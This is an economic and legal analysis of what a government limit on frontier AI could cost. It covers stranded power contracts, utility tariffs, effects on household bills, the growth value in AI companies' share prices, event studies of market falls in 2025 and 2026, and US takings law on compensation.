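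Like a take-or-pay term, a termination fee only changes who bears the loss. If the company can leave for $400 million, it will, and the power company will have to sell the electricity for $50. The power company is then $270 million worse off even after collecting the fee, so the two companies' combined loss is still $0.67 billion.

Many technology companies use virtual agreements, in which the power company sells the electricity on the market instead of delivering it to the buyer. The two then settle the difference between the market price and the fixed price. If the fixed price is $70 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $50, the buyer pays $20 per megawatt-hour, the same amount it would have lost by taking the power and reselling it.

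The stranded value also depends heavily on how long the limit lasts. If the data center reopened after five years and needed the power again, the stranded value would fall by half, to $0.33 billion.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

A utility's customer normally can't resell the service it has paid for, so it can lose more of the money it committed under a tariff than under a power purchase agreement. AEP Ohio's tariff has become a model for other states. According to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*, data center demand in central Ohio grew from 100 megawatts in 2020 to about 600 in 2024, and the utility had inquiries for more than 30,000 megawatts. It stopped signing new agreements in 2023 while it studied whether its grid could reliably serve the new demand, and proposed the tariff in 2024. The state regulator approved it in July 2025.

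AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers of 25 megawatts or more. A customer reserves capacity and may take up to four years to build up to it. The contract then lasts another eight years, for a total of up to 12 years.

Each month, the utility bills a large data center for at least 85% of its reserved capacity. The minimum was 65% under the earlier tariff, according to the law firm Vorys. It applies to the customer's peak demand, which determines how much grid equipment the customer needs, not to the electricity it uses over the month.

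A customer may leave early only after five years at full capacity, and must then pay an exit fee of 36 months of minimum charges. Together, the five years and the fee cover eight years of charges, so the customer pays at least as much as if it had stayed until the end of the term. A customer that wanted to leave later could pay for more than eight years, because ending the contract after the first term requires three years' notice.

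Suppose a 500-megawatt data center pays $8 a month for each kilowatt of demand and must pay for at least 425 megawatts, which comes to $41 million a year. If a shutdown closes the site two years after the ramp ends, the company owes six more years of minimum charges, a total of $245 million, worth $178 million today. A site that size costs about $17 billion to build, so these charges would add about 1% to the investment at risk.

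The tariff also addresses the risk that a customer fails. Unless a company has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must provide collateral or a guarantee for half of the minimum charges over the full term. A customer that cancels before service begins must reimburse all of the utility's spending on connecting the site.

Data centers' ability to transfer power capacity would be of little use under a limit. A customer can ask the utility to transfer up to a quarter of its capacity, but only to another data center on the same tariff, and the customer cannot charge more than the costs of the transfer. After a shutdown, few data centers would be left to take the capacity. Regulators could reduce the loss by allowing transfers to factories and other large customers.

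Not all of what the company owes is stranded value, either. If a factory moved in nearby and used the same lines, the utility would collect twice for some of the same equipment. According to Power Magazine, the Ohio settlement requires the utility to treat revenue from exit fees and collateral as a liability, not profit, and to propose to the regulator what to do with it. The intention is to return it to retail customers.

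Other utilities use similar terms. Ameren Missouri requires contracts of at least 12 years, plus up to five more while the customer's demand ramps up, but lets a customer cut its capacity by 20% without a fee, according to NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* (2026). Georgia lets its main utility sign large customers for up to 15 years, instead of five. Nevada's Clean Transition Tariff goes furthest. NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025) describes contracts under that tariff that last as long as the new power plant and make the customer bear the plant's full cost.

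These examples allow a rough estimate for the whole industry. The AI data centers in use at the end of 2026 will draw up to about 44 gigawatts. If all that power were bought under agreements like the one above and resold at a loss of $20 per megawatt-hour, a shutdown would strand $59 billion. Grid charges like AEP Ohio's would add up to $16 billion. The total would be about 6% or 7% of the value of the chips and data centers, or about 12% if the resale loss were $40 per megawatt-hour. Agreements for unbuilt sites would add more.

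### Plants on site and nuclear plants

The value of an on-site plant after a shutdown depends on whether its power can reach other customers. Suppose a 500-megawatt gas plant with no grid connection is worth $1 billion while it serves a data center. Once the data center closes, the owner can either sell the equipment for $500 million or spend $200 million on a grid connection that would make the plant worth $800 million. Connecting the plant is the better option because it leaves the owner with $600 million, so the stranded value is $400 million.

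On a November investor call, Alphabet (2026) described on-site power as a practical bridge for sites waiting for a grid connection. A plant that will eventually connect to the grid has a much higher salvage value than one designed to serve a single customer forever.

Alphabet also bought Intersect, a power developer, for $5.9 billion in March 2026. It valued the company's property and equipment at $5.1 billion before subtracting debt. Solar farms and other plants with a grid connection would keep much of that value in a shutdown. Goodwill made up $2.2 billion of the price, which Alphabet attributes mainly to the benefits of combining the two businesses. Alphabet bought Intersect partly to build data centers faster, so the goodwill would be much more exposed to a limit.

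Companies may commit money before a plant exists. In June 2026, Alphabet was guaranteeing up to $7.6 billion of equipment that its future power suppliers had ordered. These guarantees were due to expire by September, though Alphabet could have replaced them. If Alphabet had to pay, it might receive some of the equipment, so its loss would be the payment minus that equipment's resale value.

Contracts for nuclear power are longer. Constellation Energy signed a 20-year agreement with Microsoft in 2024 to restart Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The plant will feed the grid, offsetting the electricity that Microsoft's data centers use, so it can keep selling power if the data centers close. Microsoft would then lose the difference between the contract price and the market price. Constellation and its lenders, including the federal government, would be at risk only if Microsoft stopped paying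 or could leave the contract too cheaply.

Amazon originally planned to take power directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania. Federal regulators rejected the arrangement over concerns about who would pay for transmission, and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, restructured the contract to supply Amazon through the grid. The change makes it easier for Talen to serve other customers if Amazon no longer needs the power.

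Expanding an existing reactor risks less than building a new one. Google has agreed to support upgrades that will add 96 megawatts at two nuclear plants in Georgia. The reactors already have staff and grid connections, and Georgia Power's other customers can use the electricity.

A new reactor could lose much more, because its power is likely to be expensive. If it needed $120 per megawatt-hour to cover its costs but could sell for only $50, it would lose three and a half times as much per megawatt as in the 500-megawatt example. Most of this loss is avoidable if the limit comes before construction. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, has received the first American construction permit for a small modular reactor, but in November 2026 it had "not yet decided" whether to build the reactor, according to DiGangi (2026), in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load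 tariff*. A limit at that stage would strand little more than the cost of planning and licensing.

### What households could pay

Regulators generally let a utility charge its customers for reasonable investments, plus a return for its shareholders. When a large customer leaves, the utility still has to pay for the equipment it built for that customer. Unless a contract makes the departing customer pay, regulators must either raise other customers' bills or make the shareholders absorb the loss. When states deregulated electricity in the 1990s, most let utilities recover their stranded costs from customers.

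For example, a utility with 1.5 million customers, about as many as AEP Ohio has, spends $1 billion on lines and substations for a group of data centers. The equipment costs $110 million a year, including the return to shareholders, and the data centers would have covered all of it. If they close and owe nothing, the average customer pays $73 more a year, compared with $11 more if the data centers still owe 85% of their normal charges.

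But the data centers' contracts last 12 years and the equipment lasts 40, so the utility will have written off only 30% of the cost when the contracts end. The remaining $700 million comes to almost $470 per customer, though customers would pay it over decades. Some of the equipment could serve new demand by then. Lines that strengthen the wider grid will probably serve other users, but a substation beside an empty data center may not.

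A limit on AI would be a particularly hard test for these tariffs because many customers would leave at the same time. The Ohio regulator recognized a version of this problem in an order quoted by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which found that data centers bring "systematic, data center industry-wide risks". A utility can usually replace one failed customer with another in the same industry, but not if the law has closed the whole industry. According to testimony reported by News From The States, AEP Ohio had signed agreements to connect 4,000 megawatts of new data centers in central Ohio by 2030, about as much as the region's peak demand in 2023.

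Strict tariffs may prevent some losses by discouraging doubtful projects. The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) reports the utility's claim that speculative developers did not sign contracts once they had to make financial commitments. If so, fewer power lines would be at risk of being stranded. Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) disputes that the tariff protects customers, citing testimony from the association's own expert that it could create several billion dollars in new costs for them. Both sides have money at stake, since AEP earns a return on what it builds and manufacturers pay large power bills.

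Ordinary customers already bear some of the cost of serving data centers. Michael Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that customers in seven states will pay at least $3.1 billion for grid expansions in one year's plan, including $1.4 billion in Virginia. The states belong to PJM, the power market that covers 13 states from Illinois to the East Coast. If a limit closed the data centers, household bills might not fall, because customers would still owe the money and would have fewer large users to share it with.

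Households could also lose expected savings. Alphabet says that Entergy Arkansas expects its agreement with Google to save the utility's 738,000 customers more than $2.1 billion, or about $2,800 each. These are the utility's own projections, and both companies benefit from presenting the deal favorably. If the projections are right, a shutdown would cost those customers money even if Google paid every termination fee, and the customers, unlike Google, would have no contract on which to base a claim.

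### The March 2026 pledge

On March 4, 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and Amazon signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they promised to build, bring or buy the new power they need and to pay for all new grid upgrades that serve their data centers. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates "whether they use the electricity or not".

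Keeping that last promise after a shutdown would protect households from much of the loss. But the pledge is voluntary, and Long and Behr report that the administration has no official tools to enforce it. The proclamation sets no minimum contract length, exit fee or amount of collateral, and it has no rule on whether companies must keep paying if a new law closes their data centers. Those terms have to come from contracts and state tariffs, which regulators and courts can enforce.

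The pledge also leaves out many owners. Some neoclouds and developers have much weaker finances than the original signers and are more likely to fail after a limit. More technology companies joined in July 2026, along with utilities and Republican governors and legislators (News From The States, 2026), but the pledge remained voluntary.

It is also unclear which grid upgrades count as serving a data center, because a new line may carry power to one site and also improve service for a whole region. Microsoft has proposed that large customers in Nevada pay for equipment built specifically for their projects, plus the usual charges for the shared grid (Wilden, 2026, *Microsoft seeks Nevada tariff to shield ratepayers from data center costs*). That would protect households from paying for an abandoned substation, but they could still have to help pay for a shared grid expansion that nobody needed.

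The White House expects companies to keep their word because they need government approval for future data centers. A capacity freeze or a shutdown would weaken that incentive, since there would be few or no new data centers to approve. Governments planning a limit should make sure binding contracts require minimum payments and collateral before they announce the limit.

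## The part of share prices and company valuations that depends on further scaling

Investors value AI companies at far more than their chips, contracts and power agreements are worth. Nvidia's market value was $3.3 trillion on December 4, 2026, according to *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. That is nearly three times the value of all the AI chips and data centers in use worldwide. Much of Nvidia's value depends on chips that customers have not yet ordered. If a limit made those orders less likely, Nvidia's shares would fall at once, long before any data center went idle.

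Estimates of a limit's cost based on falls in share prices are the largest and the hardest to interpret. Owners are likely to quote them whether or not the law lets owners claim for such losses.

### Present earnings and growth

A simple formula from corporate finance splits a company's price in two:

P = E/r + G

A company's price can be written as P = E/r + G. P is the price of the whole company, E is the yearly earnings it could keep up forever without expanding, and r is the yearly return investors require. E/r is the present value of the steady earnings. A company that earns $10 a year forever is worth $100 to investors who require 10%, because $100 invested at 10% pays $10 a year. If investors pay $150, the other $50 is G, the value they expect from growth through investments the company has not yet made.

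G can be negative. Suppose a company is about to spend $100 on a data center that will earn $6 a year forever. At a required return of 10%, the data center is worth $60, so building it destroys $40 of value. If investors expect many such projects, a rule that prevents them would raise the company's share price.

### Nvidia

Nvidia reported earnings of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from $59.7 billion the quarter before. At the latest rate, it would earn $261 billion a year. The table applies the formula to the price on December 4 and on October 6, when Nvidia was worth almost $6 trillion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). The October column uses the earlier quarter's earnings, the latest available to investors at the time.

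| Required return | Value of present earnings, December | Growth value, December | Growth value, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $3.3 trillion | Almost nothing | $3.0 trillion |
| 10% | $2.6 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $3.6 trillion |
| 12% | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $4.0 trillion |

At the December price, raising the required return from 8% to 12% increases the share of Nvidia's value attributed to growth from almost nothing to a third. Both rates are defensible, so the formula can't be used to determine how much of the price depends on growth.

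The date of the share price matters even more. At 10%, the growth value fell by about $2.9 trillion in two months, although earnings rose and no government limited frontier AI. A claim for growth value based on October's share price would be five times as large as one based on December's.

The formula also treats present earnings as permanent, which is doubtful for a company that sells equipment. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion of revenue in the latest quarter, and Nvidia has to win those sales again every quarter. If investors expect present earnings to last only ten years, they are worth $1.6 trillion discounted at 10%, which leaves a growth value of $1.7 trillion, more than half the December price.

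A limit would therefore reduce both parts of Nvidia's price. If a capacity freeze ended all sales of data center chips, and profits fell in line with revenue, Nvidia would keep about $18 billion of yearly earnings, worth less than $0.2 trillion. Scher and colleagues would let owners replace worn-out chips, which would make the loss considerably smaller. The computing hardware in use at the end of 2026 would cost about $1 trillion to buy new, so replacing a fifth of it each year would cost $200 billion. With 65% of those sales, Nvidia would have data center revenue of $130 billion a year, compared with $430 billion now. It would earn about $92 billion a year in total and be worth about $0.9 trillion. Most of what investors pay for Nvidia thus depends on customers continuing to add capacity, including much of the part that the formula attributes to present earnings.

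Nvidia's growth value covers more than continued frontier scaling, meaning the training of ever larger models. It also includes expected sales of chips for inference, robots, cars and video games, perhaps sales to China if export rules loosen, and investors' trust in the management. *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, reports that Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in a single day in November when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive, less than two weeks after resigning over a personal scandal. His return did not change how much computing the labs needed.

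A large G is weak evidence that a company depends on scaling. Apple was worth $5.1 trillion in November and earned about $112 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. At 10%, the formula assigns about $4 trillion of Apple's price to growth, although Apple has never been a leading developer of frontier models. Its G is large partly because investors accept a lower return from Apple in exchange for steadier earnings.

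### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) reports that it closed that day at $97.17 a share, or about $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower valuation at the same share price. The two valuations imply 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the higher one probably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. The higher valuation was $260 billion below Anthropic's value when trading opened that morning.

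*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, a rate of $67 billion a year. The research firm Sacra reports that the company made an operating loss of $567 million. On reported earnings, E is negative, so growth accounts for more than the whole price.

This understates what Anthropic already has, because its costs include training future models, which is an investment. R&D World cites estimates by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70%. At 70%, revenue of $67 billion a year leaves $47 billion after the cost of running the models. If staff, sales and other expenses take a fifth of revenue, and tax takes a quarter of what remains, Anthropic would earn $25 billion a year from its existing models. At a 38% margin, it would earn $9 billion.

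Anthropic's value under a limit would depend as much on how long it could keep earning $25 billion a year as on its margin. At a 10% discount rate, those earnings would be worth $250 billion, a seventh of the first-day price, if they stayed level forever. They would be worth $84 billion if they shrank by 20% a year, and $500 billion if they grew by 5% a year. A limit would also not destroy the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held before the share sale.

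Without a limit, the pessimistic case would be the natural one to assume for a lab that stopped training. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, though it expects switching costs to keep customers for longer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to rivals unless its AI can help develop its successors faster. A training cap on every lab would remove much of this danger, because no rival could release a larger model either. But rivals with models nearly as good could still compete on price, and the margin on inference would probably fall. A cap on American labs alone would be considerably worse for Anthropic.

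*The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) is more hopeful about existing models. It argues that they are capable enough for almost all normal business uses and that labs could spend less on training and more on inference. It concedes that this business strategy might fail, since companies are moving some of their work to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download.

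Anthropic's computing contracts could absorb much of its earnings from existing models. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the contracts at $630 billion, of which the company cannot cancel 70%, or $441 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $44 billion a year. Running the existing models at a 70% margin takes only $20 billion of computing a year. If Anthropic rented out the surplus at a 25% discount, its yearly earnings would fall from $25 billion to $21 billion. If it found no tenants, they would fall to $7 billion.

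OpenAI is still private, so its valuation comes from fundraising. At the start of December, it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion on annualized revenue of $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). Investors had not yet agreed to that valuation, and OpenAI had already cut the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to $20 billion. In 2025, it had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*).

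Under the assumptions used for Anthropic, with a 70% margin, OpenAI would earn $19 billion a year from existing models. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth $190 billion, or 15% of the valuation OpenAI sought. The true share is probably lower, because OpenAI serves a huge number of free users.

At these prices, the two labs are together worth about $3 trillion. Existing models at current revenue, plus Anthropic's cash, account for less than $0.6 trillion of that. The other $2.4 trillion depends on growth, some of which would still happen under a training cap because the labs could sell existing models to new customers. A shutdown would leave the labs with only their cash and debts.

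### Inferring a loss from a fall in share prices

Share prices offer another way to estimate the loss, without forecasting anyone's earnings. If news raises the chance of a limit by Δp, and a company's value falls by ΔV as a result, the implied loss is:

Loss if the limit comes = ΔV / Δp

Suppose a chipmaker would be worth $1 trillion without a limit and $600 billion with one. If investors see a 5% chance of the limit, they value the company at $980 billion. News then raises the chance to 10%, and the valuation falls to $960 billion. Dividing the $20 billion drop by the 0.05 increase in probability gives the full loss of $400 billion.

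The method shows why the fall in value on the day a limit passes is a poor measure of the total loss. If investors put the chance of the limit at 90% the day before, the chipmaker would be worth $640 billion that day and would lose only another $40 billion when the limit passed. Most of the loss would have come earlier, a little with each step toward the law.

The calculation is valid only if the news changed nothing else that affects the company and investors had a particular limit in mind. Neither was true in September 2026.

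### September 14, 2026

Recent demonstrations of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks had caused alarm. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to tighten safety and slow their work on new models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other AI leaders quickly backed him. Under some proposals, governments would impose the slowdown. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported the market's reaction on Monday morning. Nvidia fell more than 3%, and an index of chipmakers fell almost 6%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell 1.6%.

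Nobody measured how much the weekend's news raised the chance of a limit (Δp), so the table uses several values. For each one, it shows the loss or gain, as a share of each company's value, that these moves would imply.

| Rise in the chance of a limit | Nvidia, down 3% | Chipmakers' index, down 6% | Alphabet, up 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | Loses 150% | Loses 300% | Gains 100% |
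| 5 points | Loses 60% | Loses 120% | Gains 40% |
| 10 points | Loses 30% | Loses 60% | Gains 20% |
| 20 points | Loses 15% | Loses 30% | Gains 10% |

Shareholders cannot lose more than 100% of a company's value, so some of these results are impossible. To explain the whole fall in the index, the probability of a limit must have risen by at least six percentage points, which is a lot for a weekend of statements. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, pointed out that the labs had not announced a moratorium on training and doubted that they were slowing down. If the probability rose by only two or three points, something else must have caused much of the fall.

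Other news could also have moved share prices that day. Brent crude oil rose above $108 a barrel, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected another increase in interest rates. Higher interest rates raise the discount rate, r, which reduces the value of distant profits the most. If oil and interest rates alone would have lowered every technology share by 1.5%, then the news about a slowdown lowered Nvidia by 1.5% and raised Alphabet by 3.5%. Assuming that news raised the chance of a limit by ten percentage points, Nvidia's implied loss from a limit falls by half, to 15%, and Alphabet's implied gain rises to 35%.

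A gain of that size seems too large, but it makes sense that chip buyers would gain. Luria expects that if progress slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. Amazon's cash flow surged similarly when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic. In terms of the formula, investors may have assigned a negative value to part of the hyperscalers' planned growth.

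Another analyst, Dan Ives, gave a different reason for buyers to gain. If OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other developers can catch up. That gain depends on the slowdown being voluntary and partial, so a rule that bound every developer would eliminate it. Either explanation could account for the rise in Meta's shares, but they have opposite implications for what Meta would lose under a binding limit.

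The comparison between companies is more reliable than the totals, because Δp is the same for all of them. Whatever Δp is, the raw moves imply that a slowdown would reduce the average chipmaker's value by about twice the percentage it would reduce Nvidia's. Investors also seem to have expected chipmakers to lose and most of the biggest chip buyers to gain.

### The falls of November 2026 and January 2025

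The fall after the US midterm elections was much larger. On November 5, two days after Democrats won control of Congress, S&P 500 companies lost nearly $3 trillion in market value (Stevenson, 2026, *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes*). Nvidia fell 9% and Broadcom 10%. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) and President Trump both linked the fall to the Democratic wins. Data centers had been an issue in several states, and MacCarthy and Klaus report that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

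They still dispute that the election caused the crash. They blame a growing recognition that AI revenue would not match the investment, and note that AI shares had already fallen sharply in October, after Gartner warned of impairment. This explains why investors were nervous, but not why the crash happened when it did, since Gartner's warning was three weeks old by then.

The election does not fully explain the timing either. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) describes a 3% rise in the Dow Jones index on Wednesday, when investors already knew the main results. Asian markets then fell overnight, and some chip companies reported weak earnings before the American market dropped on Thursday.

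Wednesday's price moves are probably a better guide than Thursday's to how investors valued restrictions on data centers. On Wednesday the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes data center equipment, fell 13%. Nvidia fell 3%, while some of the largest buyers of chips rose. The market as a whole rose that day, so it is hard to attribute the suppliers' falls to a general decline. The pattern was similar on September 14. On Thursday the largest technology companies fell too, which fits worry about the whole AI business at least as well as worry about permits.

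Applied to the $3 trillion fall, the formula gives very different answers depending on how much of the fall the election caused and how much it raised the chance of a broad American building pause. If the election caused the entire fall and raised that chance by 30 percentage points, the pause would cost shareholders $10 trillion. If it caused a third of the fall and raised the chance by 50 points, the pause would cost them $2 trillion. Both figures would also be for the wrong rule, since state restrictions on construction are much weaker than an international capacity freeze and do not limit training at all.

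Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, for reasons unrelated to regulation. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company. A week before, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had also said that the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million. Investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips.

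The fall shows how strongly Nvidia's price depended on expected demand for chips, which a limit would also reduce. But a sudden fall can be a bad forecast. Demand for chips kept growing, and by October 2026 Nvidia was worth about twice as much as it was just after the fall. A government that had used that day's prices to value a loss would have paid for a loss that didn't happen.

| Date | News | Nvidia | Large buyers of chips | Other possible causes |
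|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 27, 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model | Down 17% | Meta up; Microsoft and Alphabet down | The model was a week old |
| September 14, 2026 | Calls for a slowdown | Down 3% in the morning | Most up; Amazon down | Oil, interest rates |
| November 4, 2026 | Election results | Down 3% | Some up | General rally |
| November 5, 2026 | The same results, a day later | Down 9% | Down | Overinvestment, weak earnings, falls in Asia |

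### What an event study could add

An event study is the standard way to separate the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moves a share price. Economists use past prices to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that normal movement from the shares' return on the day of the news. The remainder, called the abnormal return, counts as evidence only if it is large compared with the shares' ordinary daily swings.

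Comparing Nvidia with the S&P 500 understates the effect of the November 5 news on its shares, because AI companies make up a large part of the index and their fall dragged it down. The index fell 4.36% that day. If Nvidia normally moves 1.8 times as much as the index, it should have fallen 7.8%. It fell 9%, which leaves an abnormal return of only −1.2%. Companies with little connection to AI would be a better comparison. Shares in makers of everyday consumer goods rose 1.5% that day, which suggests that the news was mostly about technology.

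Ordinary swings in share prices are a serious problem for the September estimate, because a single 3% move is weak evidence when shares are so volatile. On December 4, Nvidia fell almost 8%, or about $290 billion, after a report that it would be late with a quarterly filing. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) also cites disappointing revenue at OpenAI as a reason for that day's fall in AI shares. Neither reason concerned limits on AI, yet Nvidia's fall was more than twice as large as the one in September.

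Economists have run event studies on other AI news. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) found that in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, companies whose workers' tasks were more exposed to AI earned returns 0.4% a day higher than less exposed companies. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term bond yields tended to fall around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If AI news itself moves interest rates, it changes r as well as expected profits, so removing all interest-rate effects from an event study may remove part of the news's effect.

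Even a perfect event study would estimate only ΔV. Estimating Δp requires a separate measure, such as the price of a bet on whether the United States will ban training above a given threshold by a given date. Several such bets, with enough money staked to make their prices informative, would make the next episode like September's much more useful. They would also need to distinguish a cap from a freeze, since the two could move the same share price in opposite directions.

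### What buyers save when chipmakers lose

When market value falls, the loss to society can be much smaller than the loss to shareholders, because part of what a chipmaker loses is money that its customers keep.

At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, a chip that sells for $40,000 costs about $10,000 to make. If a freeze prevents the sale, the chipmaker loses about $30,000 of gross profit. The buyers' loss depends on how much the chip would have earned for all of them together.

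| New earnings for all buyers together | Chipmaker | Buyers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42,000 | Loses $30,000 | Lose $2,000 | Lose $32,000 |
| $25,000 | Loses $30,000 | Gain $15,000 | Lose $15,000 |
| None | Loses $30,000 | Gain $40,000 | Gain $10,000 |

In the first row, the chip would have provided a valuable new service, so nearly all of the chipmaker's loss is a loss to society. In the last row, the buyer wants the chip only to take customers from a rival, who buys one for the same reason. If neither buys, they divide the customers as before and both save the money. The chipmaker's lost profit is then entirely a transfer to its customers, and society also saves the $10,000 of labor, materials and factory time that would have gone into the chip.

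MacCarthy and Klaus think much of the spending on frontier training resembles the last row. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab spends vast sums on ever smaller improvements because its rival does. The hyperscalers' gains in September suggest that investors partly agree. If investors expected every chip to earn well above its price, spending less would hardly make the buyers more valuable.

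The transfers could be large. If Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were worth $9 trillion together on September 14, their gains that morning came to about $150 billion. If Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, a 3% fall in its shares would be a loss of the same size. Other chipmakers and Amazon also lost value, so shareholders as a group still lost money, but much less than the chipmakers' losses alone.

Share prices also leave out gains and losses to people who own no shares. Users may value a new AI service at far more than they pay for it, and they would lose that benefit under a freeze. Workers could lose jobs in construction or keep jobs that AI would have replaced. If the limit prevented a disaster, everyone would benefit, but very little of that benefit would be reflected in a chipmaker's share price. The fall in market value could therefore be larger or smaller than the cost to society.

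### Companies that own one another

Adding up the falls in market value also counts some losses twice, because AI companies own parts of one another. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists $15 billion from hyperscalers in Anthropic's funding round of May 2026, including $5 billion from Amazon. Microsoft and Nvidia also invested, according to Webull's *Anthropic's IPO*, and Anthropic committed to buy about $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

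Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic's May round, which valued the company at $965 billion. That stake was worth almost $9 billion at the first-day closing price. If a limit made Anthropic worthless, its market value would fall by $1.75 trillion, including Amazon's $9 billion, and Amazon's own market value should also fall by about $9 billion. Adding the two declines would count Amazon's loss twice and treat $4 billion of paper profit as money Amazon had invested.

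Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is a much bigger case. Microsoft held about 27% after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. If it still held that share with OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion, nearly $340 billion of OpenAI's value would also be part of Microsoft's value.

Microsoft is OpenAI's supplier as well as a shareholder. According to Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. If a limit ended those payments, Microsoft would lose its profit on the cloud services it sells to OpenAI as well as the value of its stake. The lost profit belongs in the total because OpenAI's valuation is what remains after it pays its suppliers, but adding the stake would count it twice, since it is already part of that valuation.

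An estimate of the loss to outside shareholders should add up the changes in value of every affected company, including those that gain, and then subtract the changes in value of the stakes these companies hold in one another. Public companies' quarterly filings show many of these stakes. Private labs disclose much less, and some investments reach them in stages or as notes that later convert into shares, so this subtraction would be approximate.

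## Which losses the law requires governments to pay for

The fall in market value is the largest loss a frontier AI limit could cause, and the one courts are least likely to make governments pay for. Property law protects what people already own, such as chips, buildings and money owed to them, much more strongly than profits they hoped to make. Governments may still choose to pay more than a court would order, to win owners' consent. American law would govern most claims, because most AI chips are in the United States.

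### Taking property and regulating its use

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Courts at first applied the clause only to direct seizures of property, but in 1922 the Supreme Court held that a regulation can also be a taking if it goes "too far". Owners are almost certain to be paid when the government seizes their property, but if a regulation only limits how they can use it, they have to prove that the regulation went too far, and they usually fail.

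The leading case on seizing movable goods is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program to stabilize raisin prices made growers hand over part of their crop for free, 47% of it in one year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the missing raisins, about $480,000, plus a penalty. The Court ruled that the government must pay when it takes movable goods, just as it must when it takes land. This was true even though the growers kept a right to any money left over from the government's sales.

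AI chips are movable goods too, so a government that collected them would owe their market value at the time. Courts usually ignore changes in value caused by the government's project. An owner could therefore expect roughly the price from before the limit, lowered by any slump that had already begun.

Courts judge rules that restrict how owners use their property by a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court considered how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations the owner had relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government had taken. It ruled against the owner, mainly because the owner could still run the station at a profit.

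*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) made an exception for land that a rule leaves with no economic use. David Lucas had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots when a new state law barred him from building houses on them. The Court held that the state had to pay unless property or nuisance law had already prohibited the houses. Few data center owners could use this exception, because their land could still hold a warehouse or a factory.

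The *Lucas* opinion gives movable goods much less protection. It says their owners should expect that new regulation might make the goods worthless, "at least if the property's only economically productive use is sale". A cloud company could argue that this does not apply to its chips, because they earn money by running customers' work. That argument would be harder for a chipmaker to make about unsold chips.

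### Expected profits and frustrated contracts

Three older cases show why governments would not have to compensate investors for most of what they stand to lose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the state had banned making beer. Peter Mugler's brewery was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else, so the ban destroyed at least three-quarters of its value. The Supreme Court refused compensation because a state may ban uses of property that it considers harmful to the public.

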